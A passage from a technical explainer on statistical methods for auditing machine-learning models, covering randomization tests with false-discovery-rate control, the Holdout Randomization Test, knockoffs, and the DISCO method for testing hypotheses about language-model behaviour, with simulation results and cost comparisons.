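Burns and colleagues simulated two models. One was their neural network that sums the absolute values of 25 features. The other had 100 features in 50 pairs, and a pair contributed to the output only if both features had absolute values of at least 3. They used 100 replacements per feature in the randomization test and set the target FDR at 0.2. The table gives the results for effects that raise the output.

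| Inputs | Model | Many replacements: FDR | Many replacements: power | One replacement: FDR | One replacement: power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Neural network | 0.139 | 0.979 | 0.212 | 0.962 |
| Independent | Paired thresholds | 0.002 | 0.393 | 0.006 | 0.836 |
| Correlated | Neural network | 0.129 | 0.716 | 0.142 | 0.611 |
| Correlated | Paired thresholds | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.073 | 0.025 |

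The FDR exceeded the target only once, at 0.212, which could be chance. The tests found almost nothing when the inputs were correlated and the model had thresholds, probably because each replacement came from a distribution whose centre depended on the other features. If that centre was far from zero, the replacement passed the threshold just as the original had, and the output did not change.

They then applied the one-shot test to Inception v3, an image classifier, and used an inpainting model to fill in the replaced patches. At a target of 0.2, the test selected 72 of 222 hand-drawn patches from 50 images and 50 of 169 patches that an automatic procedure had chosen. Moving the automatic patches by one pixel in each direction changed the results. On average, only 75% of the patches selected in at least one of two runs were selected in both.

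For text, they tested a version of BERT they had trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and used a second BERT model to supply the replacement words. At a target of 0.15, the test selected about 4% of 95,518 words and word pieces from 1,000 reviews. Many were plausible, such as "terrible", "disappointed" and "wonderful". But nobody knows which words truly mattered, so neither experiment measured the FDR. Both classifiers were old-fashioned by late 2026, and neither generates text, so the results provide little evidence about auditing a current language model.

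A bad knockoff copy can invalidate the error bound of a knockoff audit. In this test, the replacements define the null hypothesis, so a bad replacement can instead lead to a selection that is statistically correct but useless to the auditor. In one image of an airship, the test selected an empty patch of sky because the inpainting model had filled it with something unrealistic, which lowered the classifier's probability for "airship" from 0.970 to 0.811. The auditor can at least look at the altered image and see what went wrong.

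### What the guarantees cover

The one-shot test's full guarantee requires the $z_j$ to be independent, which they rarely are for features of the same input. Burns and colleagues prove a weaker bound for inputs that are independent of one another but whose features are not. This bound is $N$ times the target, where $N$ is the largest number of features tested in any input.

The reviews had about 95 tested words each, so even using the average instead of the maximum would give a bound of $95 \times 0.15 \approx 14$. The FDR can never exceed 1, so this bound is uninformative. The bound for the image experiment is uninformative too, because with 222 patches in 50 images, at least one image must have had five or more, which gives a bound of at least $5 \times 0.2 = 1$. An auditor could restore the full guarantee by testing one randomly chosen word per review, but would then test only 1,000 of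 the 95,518 words.

The test with many replacements has a sounder basis, because the Benjamini–Hochberg rule also allows some kinds of dependence between the p-values. The difficulty is resolution. With 100 replacements, no p-value can be smaller than 1/101, or about 0.0099. To select $k$ of $p$ features at level $q$, the Benjamini–Hochberg rule needs $k$ p-values of at most $kq/p$. The shortest possible list therefore has

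$$k \ge \frac{p}{q(K+1)}$$

features. With 1,000 features and a target of 0.1, at least 100 of them must reach the smallest possible p-value before the rule selects any. Knockoff+ can return a list of ten at the same target. To match that, the auditor would need 999 replacements per feature, or nearly a million model runs for a single prediction. To be able to select one feature alone, the auditor would need 9,999 replacements per feature and about ten million runs.

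This limit probably explains why power was only 0.393 in the simulation with independent inputs and paired thresholds. At a target of 0.2, the test could not select any features unless about 5% of them reached the smallest p-value. The simulation's distributions imply that about 6% of features both counted as influential and visibly affected the output, and some influential features will have missed the smallest p-value because one of their 100 replacements happened to pass the threshold.

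Auditors can save runs by stopping early. *Multiple testing with anytime-valid Monte Carlo p-values* (2024) uses p-values that remain valid whenever the analyst stops drawing replacements, so a feature can be dropped as soon as its result is settled. The stopping rule requires more care if the selection rule needs a particular kind of dependence, as Benjamini–Hochberg does. Teneggi and Sulam also test their concepts sequentially, by betting against each null hypothesis and rejecting it once the winnings are large enough. Concepts with stronger effects tend to need less data, so the method can rank the concepts as well as select them.

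### The Holdout Randomization Test

Replacing a feature many times in a fixed model predates the work on single predictions. Tansey, Veitch and colleagues (2018) used this approach in *The Holdout Randomization Test* to find features related to a true outcome. They train a model once and measure its loss on held-out data. They then replace one feature's whole column with draws based on the other features, measure the loss again, and repeat. The p-value depends on how often the replaced data give a loss as low as the real data do. Earlier randomization tests usually had to refit the model for every replacement.

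In a simulation with 500 correlated features, 40 of them influential, a cross-validated version of the test with a Lasso model averaged 45% power, compared with 15% for Lasso knockoffs. The test needed accurate replacements to control the FDR. When Tansey and colleagues shuffled each column instead, the FDR rose to nearly 80% against a target of 10%. Even when they drew replacements from a fitted model of the feature distribution, the FDR exceeded the target until they corrected for uncertainty in that model. *Sequential Conditional Independence Testing with Machine Learning Models* extends this work with a test that compares the two losses as data arrive.

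Tansey and colleagues stress that explaining a model is different from finding which features matter for the true outcome, because a model may use a feature that is null for that outcome. If an auditor used the model's own output as the outcome, the loss on the original data would be zero. Any feature whose replacements always changed at least one prediction would get the smallest possible p-value, and any feature the model did not use would get a p-value of 1. The test would then use a lot of computation just to check whether changing the feature changes the output.

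### Testing hypotheses about behaviour

An auditor who has no list of features can still test statements about what a model does, as Madras, Wang and colleagues do in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, a Google DeepMind paper from November 2026. An example of a null hypothesis is that the model writes more than 100 words at most 20% of the time when asked to summarise a famous novel. Because such a hypothesis includes a threshold, it can be true even for a dense network, so the FDR has a useful meaning.

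Madras and colleagues used language models to propose and investigate the hypotheses. In some searches, these models asked the audited model to describe its own behaviour, while in others they sent it prompts and adapted later prompts to its responses. The five tasks included finding dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English, and finding prompts for which an image model draws too many right-handed people. None of the searches included a statistical test. To estimate how many of the reported behaviours were false, the researchers tried to replicate each one with 100 new queries. The average FDR ranged from about 0.4 to 0.95, depending on the type of search.

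They then set aside half of each search's query budget to test its findings. They converted the resulting p-values to e-values and applied e-BH. The FDR fell to around the 10% target on average, but the number of true discoveries fell by 36%. In some image tasks, the estimated FDR remained well above the target. Madras and colleagues suggest some hypotheses may have been too vague to test properly.

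Part of the lost power comes from having to fix the number of hypotheses in advance. In the recipe task, the budget was 900 queries in rounds of 30, enough for up to 30 hypotheses with one round each. If the search spends three rounds on each hypothesis, it can test only ten. To select five of them at a 10% target, e-BH requires e-values of at least $30/(0.1 \times 5) = 60$ if the number is fixed at 30, but only 20 if it can use the actual number.

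Using the actual number of hypotheses may be invalid, because that number may depend on the evidence. A search could stop adding hypotheses whenever a false one looked promising. The number of hypotheses would then be small, and the threshold low, exactly when a null e-value was large.

Madras and colleagues' method, DISCO, limits what the search can learn from the evidence:

1. An agent proposes a new hypothesis or returns to an earlier one.
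2. The method sends a fresh batch of prompts to the audited model, tests the hypothesis on the responses and converts the p-value to an e-value.
3. It multiplies this e-value by those from earlier batches for the same hypothesis.
4. It tells the agent only which broad range the product falls into, without showing it the model's responses.
5. It stops testing a hypothesis once the product reaches a ceiling, set at 50 in the experiments, or after a maximum of three batches.
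6. When the budget runs out, it applies e-BH using the number of hypotheses actually tested, at a level adjusted for the remaining dependence.

Once the ranges are known, the agent learns nothing more from the exact evidence for a null hypothesis, so that evidence cannot influence how many hypotheses the agent tests. The proof also has to allow for the chance that a null hypothesis reaches the ceiling. In the experiments, the estimated upper bound on that chance averaged about 3%. The FDR is at most 10% if no null hypothesis reaches the ceiling, so the overall bound is about 13%.

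The closest alternative to DISCO searches in the same way but fixes the maximum number of hypotheses in advance. With equal budgets, DISCO made an average of 7.1 true discoveries per run on the text tasks and 6.9 on the image tasks, compared with 4.4 and 4.1 for the alternative. The estimated FDR was 1% or less for both. The gain varied by task, and both methods made only about one true discovery when asked to find visual patterns that a model could reflect correctly. Half of the DISCO runs in these averages used a variant that lets the agent see the exact evidence and relies on a different form of the bound.

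A simpler method that accepted each hypothesis as soon as its e-value reached 10 also did well on these tasks, with 7.9 true discoveries on text and 5.9 on images. But it has no FDR guarantee, and its FDR exceeded the target in simulations where real behaviours were rare. An auditor who expects most hypotheses to be false therefore has good reason to use DISCO.

The replication queries came from the same kind of prompt generator as the search, so a confirmed behaviour may not appear with differently written prompts. Madras and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it to future work.

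### How direct queries compare with repeated knockoffs

The table compares the methods for an audit of a credit model with 300 features. The amount of computation DISCO needs depends on the search budget instead of the number of features, so its entry gives the range used in the experiments.

| Method | Model calls | Main assumptions | What a selection means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knockoffs with 50 repeated draws and 10,000 applicants | 10,000, plus training 50 surrogates | An accurate model of the joint feature distribution and an admissible score | The feature adds information about the output beyond the other features |
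| Median test with a tolerance and 10,000 applicants | About 3 million | Independent applicants and sensible reference values | Replacing the feature changes the output by more than the tolerance for most applicants |
| 100 replacements per feature for one applicant | 30,001 | Suitable dependence between p-values, or a stricter rule | This applicant's value had a surprising effect compared with the replacements |
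| One replacement per feature for one applicant | 301 | Independent statistics | The same as with 100 replacements |
| DISCO | 400–900 per search | An unchanging model, valid tests and limited feedback to the agent | The behaviour departs from a stated baseline on prompts of the described kind |

Knockoffs need far fewer model calls because every draw reuses the same outputs. The difference matters little for a small credit model, which can produce three million scores quickly, but it can matter a lot for a language model. In Enkhbayar's study of SAE latents, recording the model's outputs for 4,096 sentences would take 4,096 runs. Switching off each of the 512 latents separately in every sentence would take about 2.1 million more. The auditor could use fewer sentences, or switch off only the latents that a knockoff audit had selected, though the second option would miss any that the knockoff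 filter overlooked.

Tests that query the model directly require extra calls, but they don't need a surrogate or exchangeable copies of the features. They also show how the audited model responds to a change in its inputs, which knockoffs cannot establish from ordinary outputs. Giesecke and colleagues found that AICO was nearly 100 times faster than Gaussian knockoffs for their small neural network, because it required no additional training.

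An auditor who has only a log of past inputs and outputs cannot run direct tests. These tests are also hard to interpret when a feature cannot change alone. If the auditor raises an applicant's debt but leaves the debt-to-income ratio as it was, the inputs describe an applicant who could not exist. A change in the output shows that the model uses the debt column, but may be a poor guide to what would happen if a real applicant borrowed more. If the auditor also recomputes the ratio, the test measures the effect of the applicant's debt rather than of the debt column alone. A knockoff audit avoids this choice only by treating debt, income and their ratio each as null or by testing them as a group.
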